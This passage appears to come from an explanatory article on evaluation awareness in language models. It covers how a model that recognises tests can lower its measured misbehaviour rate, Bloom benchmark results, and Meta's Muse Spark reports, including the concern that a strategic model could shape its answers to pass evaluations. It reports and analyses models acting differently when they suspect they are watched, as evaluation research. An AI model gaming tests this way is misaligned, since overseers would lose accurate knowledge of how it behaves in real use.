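Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the situations it treats as real and 5% of those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 60% of the test scenarios as tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 19%. If further training raises that share to 90%, the measured rate falls to 8.5%, even though the model's behaviour in real use would be unchanged. Replacing the scenarios doesn't fix this if the new ones are just as easy to identify as tests.

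In Bloom's published results, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly expressed suspicion that they were being tested. The three Claude models also had rates of about zero for delusional sycophancy and sabotage, which their suspicion may partly explain. Suspicion cannot be enough on its own to produce low rates, though, because Grok 4's rates were between 43% and 70% on all four behaviours.

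When Gupta and colleagues excluded conversations in which Sonnet 4.5 seemed to recognise that it was being tested for self-preference, along with unrealistic and invalid ones, the elicitation rate rose slightly. They warn that models could recognise tests more often in future if Bloom's scenarios enter their training data.

A model may recognise public tests more easily than private ones. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, says that the language model Muse Spark often mentioned being tested on public benchmarks, but almost never did on Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities. The data-labelling company Kili Technology gives Meta's figures as 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Muse Spark, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model.

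Meta then looked for effects on behaviour and found them in 3 of 20 evaluations, mostly external ones with public materials. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release the model. Meta thinks the materials being public may have contributed. Alternatively, the content may have made the difference, since an artificial moral dilemma may look more like a test than a technical question does. Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing new dilemmas in the style of the public ones, keeping them private, and checking whether the model recognises them as tests just as often.

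A model's stated suspicions are also an incomplete measure, because a model that rarely mentions tests may still be good at recognising them. When Meta prompted models to identify evaluations, Muse Spark scored 42.9, about the same as GPT-5.4 (43.8) and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.4).

Such scores can be hard to interpret, as those of Muse Spark's successor show. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a misbehaviour score on the agentic misalignment test that fell from 47.7 to 1.1 between the two versions. The score for situational awareness, a model's ability to work out facts about its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. The new version may behave better, and its scores on several other safety tests also improved. But a model that had become better at recognising a well-known public test could produce the same drop. Meta had already conceded in April that a sufficiently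 strategic model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out.
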